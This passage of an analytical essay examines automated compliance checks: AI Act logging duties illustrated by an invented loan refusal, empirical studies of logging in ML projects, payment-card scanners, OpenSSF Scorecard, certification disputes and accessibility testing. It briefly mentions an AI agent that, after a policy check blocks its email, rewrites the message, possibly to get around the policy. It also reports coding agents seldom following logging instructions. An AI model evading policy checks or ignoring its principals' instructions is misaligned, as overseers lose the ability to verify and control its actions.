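Someone explaining an old decision needs more than a saved copy of the model. They also need the system's logs to know what the model received and what the company did with its answer. Article 12 of the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after sale, and overseeing it in use.

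Article 12 requires a logging capability, so a scanner has some reason to look for a logging library. But the article ties the capability to those three tasks. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The aai-institute's engineering guide *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record.

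Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 19*, sets this duty for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the matching duty for deployers. Financial institutions subject to governance rules under EU financial services law keep the logs with the records those rules require.

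Two draft standards should eventually add detail. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers when a system should write a log entry, what the entry should contain, and who may read, change or delete it. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), that draft was at its final stage in June 2026, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was out for enquiry. The log contents VDE lists are mostly about errors, such as error codes, failed operations and retries. A system can refuse a loan unfairly without any such error, so a provider that logged only those items could be unable to explain the refusal.

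### A refused loan, four months later

Suppose a bank refuses a woman's loan application on 3 March 2028, after the high-risk rules have taken effect. The bank's program retrieves the bank's lending rules and sends them with her application to a language model run by another company. The model returns a risk score of 0.64, and the program recommends refusal for any score above 0.60. A loan officer confirms the refusal. On 3 July the applicant challenges it, and an investigator asks the bank what happened.

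The log shows that the model was given €2,400 as the applicant's monthly income. Her application form lists €4,200, so two digits were swapped before the figure reached the model. To find out whether the correct figure would have changed the result, the investigator needs to rerun the application with the lending rules and model in use on 3 March. But the bank replaced its lending rules in April, and the supplier replaced the model in May. Without a record of the old versions, a new run would test a different system. If the model samples its answers at random, the investigator also needs its settings and should repeat the run several times, because a single score could be due to chance.

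The table lists what the investigator needs and what three kinds of check could confirm from the code. An import check looks for the line "import logging". A structured-logging check looks for calls that write named fields, such as "income" or "score". A data-flow check traces a value through the program to see whether it reaches the logger.

| Item | What it would settle | Import check | Structured-logging check | Data-flow check |
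|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether the model received her real income | No | A field with that name exists | Yes |
| Model and prompt version | What produced the score | No | A field with that name exists | Partly, because a supplier can change a model without changing its name |
| Retrieved documents | Which lending rules applied | No | A field with that name exists | Yes |
| Sampling settings | How far the score could vary by chance | No | A field with that name exists | Yes, if the bank's code sets them |
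| Output | The score, threshold and recommendation | No | A field with that name exists | Yes |
| Human action | What the loan officer saw and did | No | A field with that name exists | Only if the review takes place in the same program |
| Time | The order of events | No | Often, since many structured loggers add it | Often |
| Integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record | No | No | No |

Even a "yes" means only that the program would send the value to the logger if it reached that line, not that an entry for 3 March exists. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limit of all checks made before deployment, which can find likely gaps in the code but can't certify what a particular run recorded.

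Nian and colleagues also distinguish coverage (whether an action appears in the log at all) from fidelity (whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action). A log might record that each database query happened but omit the question and the answer. They prove that if a rule depends on a certain field and no relevant entry contains it, nobody can tell from the log whether the system followed the rule. For example, if the bank's policy requires an officer to approve every refusal but the log has no field for approval, the log can't show whether the bank followed its policy, however many entries it has.

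The officer's part is probably the hardest to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on systems that people and AI operate together, argues that logging inputs, outputs, versions and errors isn't enough to comply with Article 12 in high-risk work of this kind, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carries out. The bank's log might show "confirmed" whether the officer spent ten minutes on the file or clicked a button without opening it.

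### What developers log

Studies of real projects suggest that machine-learning developers log mainly to help themselves build models. In *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Khomh and Li (2023) examined 110 open-source GitHub projects, excluding small ones such as tutorials and student assignments, and found about 21,000 log statements. Of these projects, 86 (78 per cent) contained at least one log statement. The average was one per 290 lines of code, compared with one per 51 in an earlier study of Java programs and one per 30 in C and C++.

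Because 78 per cent of projects contain a log statement, passing a check for one is only weak evidence of adequate records. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 20 per cent of projects keep adequate records, and that all of these contain a log statement. Then 26 per cent of the projects that pass would have adequate records, compared with 20 per cent of all projects.

The researchers also classified a sample of roughly 2,000 statements by the stage of work they belonged to.

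| Stage | Share of log statements |
|---|---|
| Model training | 35.8% |
| Code outside the machine-learning parts | 19.5% |
| Data processing | 15.8% |
| Data collection and loading | 14.5% |
| Model evaluation | 6.2% |
| Model deployment | 3.7% |

The rest didn't fit clearly into any stage. Typical messages record that a dataset has loaded or how long a training round took, which would not help the refused applicant. The share for deployment is low partly because many open-source projects stop at a trained model and leave the product to someone else. A bank's private code may look different. Still, most open-source projects that pass a logging check probably pass because of statements unrelated to decisions about people.

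*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, examined 85 projects whose developers had shown some interest in responsible AI by using at least one of 20 software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. The researchers extracted 2,937 log statements and classified 340 of them by hand. Of these, 249 (73 per cent) contained no metric, only general messages such as debugging notes. Another 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance, 15 recorded model weights, and 11 were unclear.

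The researchers concluded that developers don't log metrics for fairness, privacy or explainability, even though 14 of the projects called functions from fairness libraries. A developer can calculate a fairness score and view it on screen without saving it. The team emailed 2,735 contributors to ask about their practices and got 22 replies, too few to generalize about the profession. One respondent said that logging supported responsible AI "in no way, because the top-down commitment is missing."

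These figures are more relevant to monitoring than to the loan case. The investigator needs a log entry with the applicant's income, the score and the decision, but such an entry would count as having no metric. The bank could also calculate approval rates by group later from a complete set of these entries, if it had lawful access to data on group membership. The study does show that a project can use a fairness library, another indicator a scanner could easily find, without keeping a record of fairness.

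Neither study measured whether anyone could reconstruct a decision from the logs. *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to catalogue bad logging practices across 444 projects with 86,143 log statements, but has no results yet.

### Software that agents write and software that acts

AI agents now write some of the code that a scanner reads. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, compared 4,550 code changes proposed by agents with 3,276 proposed by people in the same open-source projects. In 58 per cent of the projects, agents changed logging less often than people did. When the task description included a request to change logging, agents complied in 5 of 15 cases. When a standing instruction file included a request to add logs, they complied in 3 of 36 cases,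 although some agents may never have received the file. People made 72.5 per cent of the later repairs to the agents' logging.

Ouatiti and colleagues suggest automated checks that block code without logging, because bad logging rarely makes a test fail. This is a good use for a presence check, since software can reliably identify missing log statements. Their text patterns found log statements with 96 per cent precision and 94 per cent recall in a sample of 380 changes. Judging the statements is harder than finding them. As Chen and Jiang (2019) observe in *Extracting and studying the Logging-Code-Issue-Introducing changes*, logging code is much harder to verify than the code for a program's features.

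AI agents also need more detailed records, because a single request can lead to dozens of steps. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, gets blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it.

An agent's records may not come from its own code. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes logging built into an agent from tools that intercept its calls to other systems. A company that uses such a tool could have excellent records without a log statement in its repository, and would then fail a check that looks for logging imports.

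Good records for agents are feasible. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that ran on 19 days of a 23-day period and produced 41.3 MB of records, a rate that would produce roughly 330 MB in six months. Its developers used only these records to reconstruct a 56-second episode with six model calls and five tool calls. Nian and colleagues report that another system, Aegis, checked each tool call before it ran and wrote a signed record, which added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Both results come from the systems' own developers, but the results make it harder to argue that adequate logging is too slow or expensive.

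### How a log can exist and fail

The hiring program described earlier loses its messages because it logs them at the "info" level, which Python discards by default. This could easily happen elsewhere, since "info" was one of the two most common levels in the 110 projects.

Messages that do reach the log can still be useless. Both of these invented lines could come from the loan system:

```
WARNING application processed, score high, see file
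2028-03-03T10:14:22Z event=credit_decision application=58213 income=2400 model=risk-4.2 score=0.64 threshold=0.60 decision=refuse
```

An investigator could find the lower line by searching for the application number, and could count all refusals that month. The upper line has no date, number or score, and thousands of others would look the same.

Logs may also be deleted too early, because many programs overwrite the oldest entries once their log files reach a total size limit. If the bank's limit is 60 MB and it writes 10 MB a day, the entry for 3 March disappears around 9 March, long before the complaint and the end of the six-month minimum. Like the nightly deletion in the earlier example, this limit may be set outside the code. Even six months may be too short for loans that run for years, so the law's phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" matters.

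The bank also has an interest in what the log contains, and its own administrators may be able to edit it. Nian and colleagues grade protection against this on four levels. At the first level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder existing ones. At the third, each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it, so a changed entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. At the fourth, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the record without relying on the original system. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, and one who also holds the signing key could sign the altered version, so someone outside the bank should hold the key or a copy of the latest hash. None of these protections helps if the program recorded the wrong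 income or left an entry out.

A company can keep perfect logs that nobody reads until a complaint arrives. If the digit-swapping error affected hundreds of applicants, a weekly comparison of logged incomes with application forms might have caught it in March. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that deployers often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It suggests better evidence, including a named reviewer, a defined trigger for intervening, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

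More thorough automated checks can catch some of these failures. Paul and Nandy's framework has seven criteria for Article 12, including tamper-evidence, retention and an identifier that links all records of one request. That identifier would let the investigator connect the application, the retrieved rules and the score. However, no criterion covers whether anyone reads the logs, and Paul and Nandy leave open how much detail Article 12 requires when a system's output varies between runs.

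### Logs that contain too much

Logging everything would solve some of these problems but create a privacy problem. The loan application may include the woman's address, debts and family circumstances, and someone could steal or misuse each extra copy. *Using Deep Learning to Generate Complete Log Statements (2022)* cites a study of logging in mobile apps in which 4 per cent of the apps leaked sensitive data. EU data protection law also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary.

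A check that rewards more logging can favor programs that expose more personal data. A program that copies every application in full into a log open to all the bank's engineers would pass all three checks in the table on its input, while a more careful program might fail at least one. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that systems for tracing agents support redaction, limits on retention, or summaries in place of full content. But redaction can remove the fact in dispute. If the bank had blanked out incomes in its log, the investigator could not have found the swapped digits.

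The bank could instead keep the exact data sent to the model in a restricted store and put only a reference number and a hash in the general log. The investigator could then retrieve the input and confirm that it hadn't changed, and engineers fixing routine faults would not see the applicant's income. This works only if the bank keeps the stored input for as long as the log entry that refers to it.

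## Security compliance: scanners, certificates and repository scores

AI Act scanners are too new for anyone to know how the systems that pass them turn out, but security compliance has a longer record. For about two decades, companies have used scanners, questionnaires and certificates to show that their systems are secure, and independent researchers have tested some of the results.

### Payment-card scanners

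A shop that takes card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which is maintained by a council that the major card brands set up. Every quarter the shop fills in a questionnaire about its own security, and an outside company scans its website. Only larger merchants, roughly those with more than a million card transactions a year, may also need an auditor to visit, so most online shops rely on the scan and their own answers.

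Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off. Six of the flaws concerned data stored inside the shop, such as passwords kept as plain text, which no outside scan can detect. The other 29 were within the scope of the scans, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of them to get a certificate. The researchers ordered scans from six vendors, fixed only the flaws each vendor required them to fix, and counted those that remained when the shop passed.

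| Yearly price | Approved by the council | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed | Of those left, found but tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| $2,995 and $495 (shared technology) | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| $236 | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| $804 | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

The scanners' recall ranged from 24 to 72 per cent, and price did not reliably predict it. The most expensive vendor's scan found exactly what the $495 scan did, because the cheaper vendor used the more expensive vendor's infrastructure.

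These scans tested how the shop behaved, unlike a search for "import logging". Each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, many designed to provoke a fault. Even so, none of the six found either of the two SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker insert database commands through a login form. None reported that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection.

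All six scanners detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which should mean automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but only two vendors failed the shop for it. More sensitive scanners would not have prevented these errors, because the vendors already had the finding.

The strictest vendor's scanner also flagged a harmless feature that lets shoppers change currency as an injection flaw, so the researchers had to rewrite sound code to get their certificate.

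In May 2019 the team also examined 1,203 working shops with a tool that ran 17 tests without disrupting the sites. It found that 1,031 of them (86 per cent) had at least one flaw that should have blocked certification. The tool seems accurate, since a manual check of its results on 100 of the sites found only one false finding. But the researchers didn't know which shops had passed a scan. They assumed that most had because banks require it, and they acknowledge that some banks may not have looked closely at the reports.

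The 86 per cent figure also depends heavily on one test. On 63 per cent of the sites, pages loaded external scripts without checking them for tampering, a flaw that only one of the six commercial scanners had reported on the test shop. The next most common blocking flaw, found on 23 per cent of the sites, was missing security headers, which tell a browser how to protect the visitor. If the script test is too strict, we can be sure only that at least 23 per cent of the sites fell short.

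The questionnaire covers far more of the standard than the scan does. The longest version has 340 questions, of which 271 concern company policies and the capabilities of the shop's software, which no outside scan can verify. A scanner could verify 31 of the remaining 69 technical questions, or 9 per cent of the whole form. The bank has to trust the shop's answers to the rest. This gap between the standard and the check would exist even if every scanner had perfect recall.

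A vendor that fails too many shops may lose customers to a lenient rival. Rahaman and colleagues think the council can counter this pressure because it decides which vendors to approve. A council member told them the council keeps changing its test sites so vendors can't learn the answers, and warns or removes vendors after customers complain. Anyone can publish an AI Act scanner without passing such a test.

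### Problems that remain under full compliance

Even a perfect scanner would be limited by the faults of the standard it checks. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for such faults in three American security standards for federal tax information, card payments and the electric grid. They read each standard as a literal checklist and asked what could still go wrong in an organisation that met every item.

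They identified 148 issues of varying severity. Experts at organisations that use the standards then assessed 49 of them, confirmed that 36 were present in their own workplaces, and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. The experts came from a few partner organisations, so 36 out of 49 is not a reliable estimate for industry in general, but it does show that some of the issues occur in practice.

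The compliance experts confirmed that organisations often use these standards as checklists, as the literal reading assumes, though a sensible security team would do more than the text requires. Software can only use a standard as a checklist. The researchers had mixed success in reporting their findings because they could find no clearly defined process for telling a standards body that its standard has a security problem. Harmonised standards for the AI Act will have faults too, and a provider that finds one will need somewhere to report it.

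### How OpenSSF Scorecard works

Scorecard is the tool most similar to an AI Act code scanner. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group sponsored by the Linux Foundation, launched it in November 2020 as a free tool. It runs up to 18 checks on a project's GitHub repository, scores each from 0 to 10 and combines the results into one score. Each check is weighted by how serious Scorecard's developers consider the risk.

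| Weight | Number of checks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Dangerous-Workflow: are there automated scripts that an outsider could hijack? |
| 7.5 | 8 | Code-Review: did a second person approve recent changes? Maintained: has anyone worked on the project in the past 90 days? |
| 5 | 5 | Security-Policy: is there a file called SECURITY.md? |
| 2.5 | 4 | License: is there a licence file? |

The score is a weighted average:

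score = sum of (weight × result) ÷ sum of weights

If the tool can't reach a conclusion on a check, it records −1 and leaves that check out of both sums. Suppose a project gets 10 for Dangerous-Workflow, 10 for having no compiled programs in the repository (weight 7.5), 10 for its licence and 0 for Code-Review. Its score on those four checks is 200 ÷ 27.5, or 7.3. If Code-Review had been inconclusive, the score would have been 200 ÷ 20, or 10. Leaving out inconclusive checks is fair to projects that the tool can't read properly, but two projects can then get the same score from very different amounts of evidence.

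The checks differ in what they examine as well as in weight. A search for SECURITY.md, like a search for a model card, tests only whether the document is present. Code-Review looks at the last 30 changes and Maintained looks at the dates of recent work, so both use records created by the work itself. A developer can add a file in a minute, but 30 reviewed changes require 30 approvals, even if the reviewers don't read the code. Most of the AI Act checks described earlier test for presence, and few look at a project's history, although it is in the same repository.

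### What a hand review found

*OpenSSF Scorecard* (Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues, 2022) compares the tool's results with the researchers' own reading of 750 repositories, 50 for each of the 15 checks that had data. The researchers chose widely used packages from PyPI and npm, the main registry for JavaScript software.

Some checks missed good practice that took an unexpected form. Eleven of the 50 repositories in the Security-Policy sample told people how to report a vulnerability, but through a different channel or file. Twelve had a licence in a file that the tool didn't search. The check for tools that update a project's dependencies (the outside packages it uses) recognised only two such tools, so a team that used another or updated dependencies by hand scored 0. For those two tools, the check could confirm only that someone had switched the tool on, not that it was running or that anyone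 accepted its updates.

A more serious error inflated scores instead. Four checks looked for problems, so an empty repository scored 10 on all four because it contained none. Likewise, a project with no automated workflows scored 10 for workflow safety. The OpenSSF team agreed to fix this. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, later confirmed on samples of 50 repositories that three of the checks now return an inconclusive result when there is nothing to inspect.

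| Check | npm packages scoring above 0 in the 2022 study | npm repositories with an inconclusive result in the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous workflows | 99.8% | 73.2% |
| Dependencies fixed to exact versions | 99.8% | 72.2% |
| Workflows with limited permissions | 84.4% | 74.4% |

The two studies used different sets of projects, so the columns don't measure the correction exactly. Still, most of the near-universal success in 2022 seems to have come from projects that had nothing to check. Regula's score of 97 out of 100, which falls as the scanner finds signs of risk, has the same weakness.

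Scorecard's Dangerous-Workflow check works when a project has a workflow to read. The researchers built a dummy project with a deliberate weakness and took control of its build machine by typing a command into the title of a bug report. Scorecard flagged the weakness and identified the exact line.

### Do higher scores go with better security?

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) was the first attempt to test whether packages with higher scores have fewer vulnerabilities. It compared scores with the number of publicly reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 npm and PyPI packages. Higher scores were associated with more vulnerabilities, with half a vulnerability more for each extra point. The relationship was statistically significant but weak, and the score accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in vulnerability counts.

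It would be a mistake to conclude that good practice makes software less secure, because a reported vulnerability is one that somebody found:

reported vulnerabilities = actual vulnerabilities × share that people find

Suppose two packages have ten flaws each. Security researchers have found eight in the first, which thousands of companies use, and one in the second, which hardly anyone uses. If the popular package also has more developers and therefore more code review, it will have both a higher score and more known flaws, although the two are equally flawed. Popularity is a confounder here because it affects both the score and the number of flaws found.

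Zahan and colleagues suspected this. The packages in their data averaged 72 million downloads a year, and their model did not control for popularity. A good practice can also raise the count directly, because a team that reviews its code finds more flaws and may report them.

Another problem is that the researchers built their sample from vulnerability databases, so all 2,422 packages had at least one reported vulnerability. The sample therefore can't show whether packages with high scores are more likely to have none.

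Zahan and Williams tried to correct these faults with a much larger study of 146,951 npm repositories. They counted the vulnerabilities open in each project at the time, including those inherited from dependencies. They also measured how long projects took to install new versions of their dependencies and to replace versions known to be vulnerable. Their models accounted for each project's age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies.

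This time, higher scores were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities and quicker updates. Zahan and Williams interpret their coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer open vulnerabilities for each extra point. But this type of model uses logarithms, so a coefficient of −1.4 would normally mean about 75 per cent fewer. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

They then used propensity score matching, which pairs each project scoring above the median with a lower-scoring project of similar age, size and popularity. The results for open vulnerabilities and routine updates stayed in the same direction, but the result for vulnerable dependencies reversed. In the simpler model, higher scores were associated with faster replacement of these dependencies. After matching, the high-scoring projects took about 75 days longer to replace them. The average replacement time was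 about 1,085 days, and only 15 per cent of the projects had any data on this measure.

The pattern also varied by project type. High-scoring projects replaced vulnerable dependencies faster if they were larger, newer and more popular, but slower if they were small and old. Zahan and Williams suggest that security practices may add overhead that a small team can't easily absorb. That is possible, but the data are a single snapshot, so they can't show whether the practices came before the delays.

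### A circular part of the score

The most favourable result may be partly circular. One of Scorecard's 18 checks counts known open vulnerabilities, and Zahan and Williams took their vulnerability count from that check. They don't report removing it from the total score before comparing the score with the count. If they left it in, some of the correlation is automatic, because open vulnerabilities lower a project's score.

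Under the published weights, about ten checks count towards the score of a typical npm repository with no automated workflows, and their weights add up to 57.5. The vulnerability check has a weight of 7.5, so a project that drops from 10 to 0 on that check alone loses 75 ÷ 57.5, or about 1.3 points, from its overall score. That is a large difference in a population where 90 per cent of repositories score below about 3.6.

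The result for routine updates is more modest, but it doesn't have this flaw because no check measures update speed directly. Zahan and Williams propose update speed as a stand-in where vulnerability data are missing, reasonably assuming that teams that keep up to date also install security fixes.

A practice may predict an outcome well but in the wrong direction. Code review, active maintenance, fixed dependency versions and branch protection (rules on who may change the main version of the code) were the strongest predictors of the outcomes. But when the researchers compared matched projects, those with more code review had more open vulnerabilities, which the researchers attribute to reviewers finding more. All five practices they tested this way were associated with slower replacement of vulnerable dependencies.

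Validating AI Act scores against real harms raises the same difficulty. A company with complete logs and a working complaints procedure will discover more wrongful rejections than a company with neither, and will probably report more. If researchers used reported incidents as their outcome, careful companies could look worse. The validation study described earlier avoids this by having assessors examine the records of every system in the sample, whether or not anyone has complained.

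### Where a short checklist helps

The best evidence in favour of checklists comes from schemes with a few basic requirements. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For the "Plus" version, an assessor also tests the company's computers.

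*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) assessed whether the five controls would protect small firms against 200 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. It concluded that the controls would wholly or partly mitigate more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities. The assessment assumed that a company had the controls in place, so it doesn't show how many certified companies do. It also excluded skilled attackers who write their own tools.

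Insurance data come closer to measuring outcomes. The British government reported in 2024 that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. However, these organisations chose whether to take part. A company that gets a certificate may also train its staff better and keep better backups, which would reduce claims even if the certificate did nothing. Those habits are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so some of the benefit is probably real.

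American insurance data suggest which controls matter most. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023) compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. Companies that used hardening techniques, which apply secure settings to computers systematically, were more than five times less likely to have a cyber incident. Multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, made a much smaller difference, and only when a company used it for all its important systems and accounts. A yes-or-no question about multifactor authentication would therefore miss how widely a company uses it. The companies also answered for themselves, and a company with something to hide from its insurer may not answer truthfully.

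In both examples, the checklist items provide most of the protection themselves, because a firewall or a promptly installed update blocks attacks directly. An AI Act scan checks for items such as a logging library or a model card, which protect nobody until someone uses them to record useful information and someone else reads it.

Organizations can own security products without really using them. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013 in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* They distinguished hospitals that adopt technology substantively, by building it into daily work, from those that adopt it symbolically, to look responsible to outsiders. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology was less effective in hospitals classified as symbolic adopters in their model, and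 where it did help, the benefit took time to appear.

The researchers used a statistical model to sort hospitals into the two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time, without watching staff at work. The model linked the symbolic group to traits such as being small, older, for-profit and less inventive with technology. Small hospitals may just have less money to run the security products they buy, which would look the same in the data. In either case, an inventory of those products would have been a poor guide to a hospital's risk of a breach.

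### Delve and the evidence behind a certificate

Companies that sell software to other businesses often need a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate before a large customer will sign a contract. For SOC 2, an independent accountant examines a company's security controls and gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies how an organisation manages information security. Gathering the evidence is tedious, and some companies now sell software that collects the screenshots, settings and policies automatically. The auditor is supposed to test this evidence and reach an independent conclusion.

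Two students left MIT in 2023 to found Delve, one of these companies. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), it reached a valuation of $300 million and joined the start-up programme Y Combinator. In *Delve* (2026), published on 19 March, the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused the company of "producing fake evidence" and of writing auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without real scrutiny. The writer also alleged that Delve skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant. According to a timeline from Infinity Compliance (2026), the claims were based on a leaked spreadsheet that allegedly contained hundreds of draft reports.

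Delve denied the accusations. It said it had never signed an audit report and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final opinions. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), it also denied supplying customers with ready-made evidence and described the material as standard templates.

By both the accusation and the denial, customers' assurance depended on the auditors. Templates would do little harm if the auditors tested each company's controls properly. But if they approved whatever the software produced, the certificate would confirm only that a complete set of documents existed, as a presence check does.

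Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports an allegation that different clients received identical audit reports, which Delve attributes to templates. Identical descriptions of a password policy would be likely whether or not Delve's explanation is true, so they are weak evidence either way. Identical test results would be much stronger evidence against it, because two unrelated companies are unlikely to have had the same number of staff accounts sampled on the same day with the same exceptions.

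Soon after the accusations, Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. The Tech describes this as quietly dropping the company, while Delve's co-founder calls it a parting of ways. Customers including Wispr Flow and Lovable announced they were moving to competitors. In a statement on 4 April, reported in a second post by Infinity Compliance (2026), Delve said that cybersecurity and forensic investigations had kept it from commenting earlier. It also offered customers free repeat audits and independent penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. These events don't settle whether the allegations are true, because a customer might leave to protect its reputation and an innocent company might offer new audits to restore confidence.

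### LiteLLM's certificates and its malware

Attackers compromised LiteLLM, the project that scored 48 per cent on Shotwell's AI Act scan. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that they obtained a publishing token, a digital key for releasing new versions of a package. The token leaked through a compromised dependency involving Trivy, a security scanner. The attackers used it to publish versions of LiteLLM containing malware that ran on installation, collected passwords and files, and sent them to a remote server.

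LiteLLM said on its website at the time that it had SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve had handled that certification work. Four days later LiteLLM announced, without mentioning Delve, that it would seek both certifications again using Vanta, a Delve competitor, and that it was looking for independent auditors to verify its compliance.

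The malware doesn't prove that the certificates were false. A SOC 2 opinion covers certain controls over a past period and doesn't guarantee that nobody will break in later. An auditor who tests a sample of controls can also miss a weak one in good faith. The attackers got in through another party's compromised software, which can happen to a company whose own controls work as described.

The likelihood ratio indicates how strongly a breach suggests that a company's certificate is baseless. Suppose that 3 per cent of companies with properly audited certificates suffer a serious breach in a given year, compared with 6 per cent of companies whose certificates rest on fabricated evidence (both figures are invented). The ratio is 2. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a certificate was baseless should raise that to 18 per cent after a breach. That justifies asking questions,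 but the certificate would probably still be sound. A year without a breach would lower the estimate only from 10 to 9.7 per cent, so a clean record would be even weaker evidence that the audit was real.

Even if every allegation against Delve were true, the attack might have been unrelated, since a genuine audit might not have examined how LiteLLM stored that token or which tools could read it. To find out whether the certificates were sound, an investigator would need the auditors' working papers, which should record who tested each control, when, with which samples and with what result. The investigator could then compare a few entries with LiteLLM's own records from the same dates. If the papers recorded a review of staff access on a day when none took place, that would be evidence of fabrication, whether or not anyone had attacked the company.

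## Web accessibility: what automated tests find and miss

Web accessibility is how well people with disabilities can use a site. It is a good area for comparing an automated check with what the check is meant to measure, because anyone can open a web page, while outsiders seldom see an auditor's working papers or a bank's logs. A tester can run the tool, then go through the same page by hand with a keyboard and a screen reader, which is software that reads pages aloud for people who can't see them.

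### The guidelines and how a tool applies them

The usual standard for web accessibility is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), written by the World Wide Web Consortium. *Comparing automatic accessibility testing tools*, by Lempola, Poranen and Zhang, explains that WCAG has four principles (content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust), each with testable requirements called success criteria. Version 2.1 has 78 criteria, with 30 at level A, 20 at AA and 28 at AAA. Laws usually require level AA, which means meeting all 50 criteria at levels A and AA.

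An accessibility linter loads a page in a browser, lets its scripts run, and applies rules to each element of the result. Some criteria suit this well because they contain a number. For contrast, the tool calculates the brightness of the text and its background on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

contrast = (lighter brightness + 0.05) ÷ (darker brightness + 0.05)

Black text on a white background has a contrast ratio of 21:1, and ordinary text needs at least 4.5:1. In *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews*, Roselli (2023) reviewed one site's home page and found grey placeholder text on a dark grey background, which works out to about 3.5:1. That background appears only in the site's dark theme, so a tool that scans only the light theme won't find the problem.

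Criteria about meaning are much harder to test automatically. WCAG requires a text alternative for images that carry information, such as an online pharmacy's picture of a label that reads "Take one tablet twice a day". Developers usually put the alternative in an attribute called "alt".

| Alternative text in the code | What a rule can conclude | What a blind customer hears |
|---|---|---|
| None | Failure | Nothing useful |
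| alt="label.png" | Text is present, though it looks like a file name | "label.png" |
| alt="" | Pass, because this marks an image as decorative | Nothing |
| alt="Take two tablets twice a day" | Pass | Twice the correct dose |
| alt="Take one tablet twice a day" | Pass | The instruction |

Better rules can catch the case in the second row. WebAIM, an accessibility group in Utah, scans the home pages of the top million websites every year with its own tool, WAVE. In 2025 it found that 13.4 per cent of images with alternative text had questionable text, such as "image", a file name or a repeat of nearby text (WebAIM, 2025). No rule that checks only the code can distinguish the last two rows, because that requires looking at the picture.

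### Two percentages from the same data

Vigo, Brown and Conway compared six tools with expert reviews in *Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* (2013). The tools had tests for 23 to 50 per cent of the success criteria and found 14 to 38 per cent of the violations. Some of the tools that found the most also raised more false alarms.

A much higher figure comes from Deque, which maintains the free testing library axe-core and sells products built on it. Its report, *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report*, analyses more than 2,000 first-time audits of its customers, covering over 13,000 pages or page states. Deque's tools found 57 per cent of the 294,958 issues identified, and human testers found the rest.

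| Success criterion | Issues | Found by the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast of text | 88,714 | 83% |
| Name, role, value (what a control is called and does) | 48,287 | 54% |
| Text alternatives for images and other non-text content | 23,701 | 68% |
| Order in which the keyboard reaches items | 9,553 | 0% |
| Everything works from the keyboard | 9,412 | 2% |
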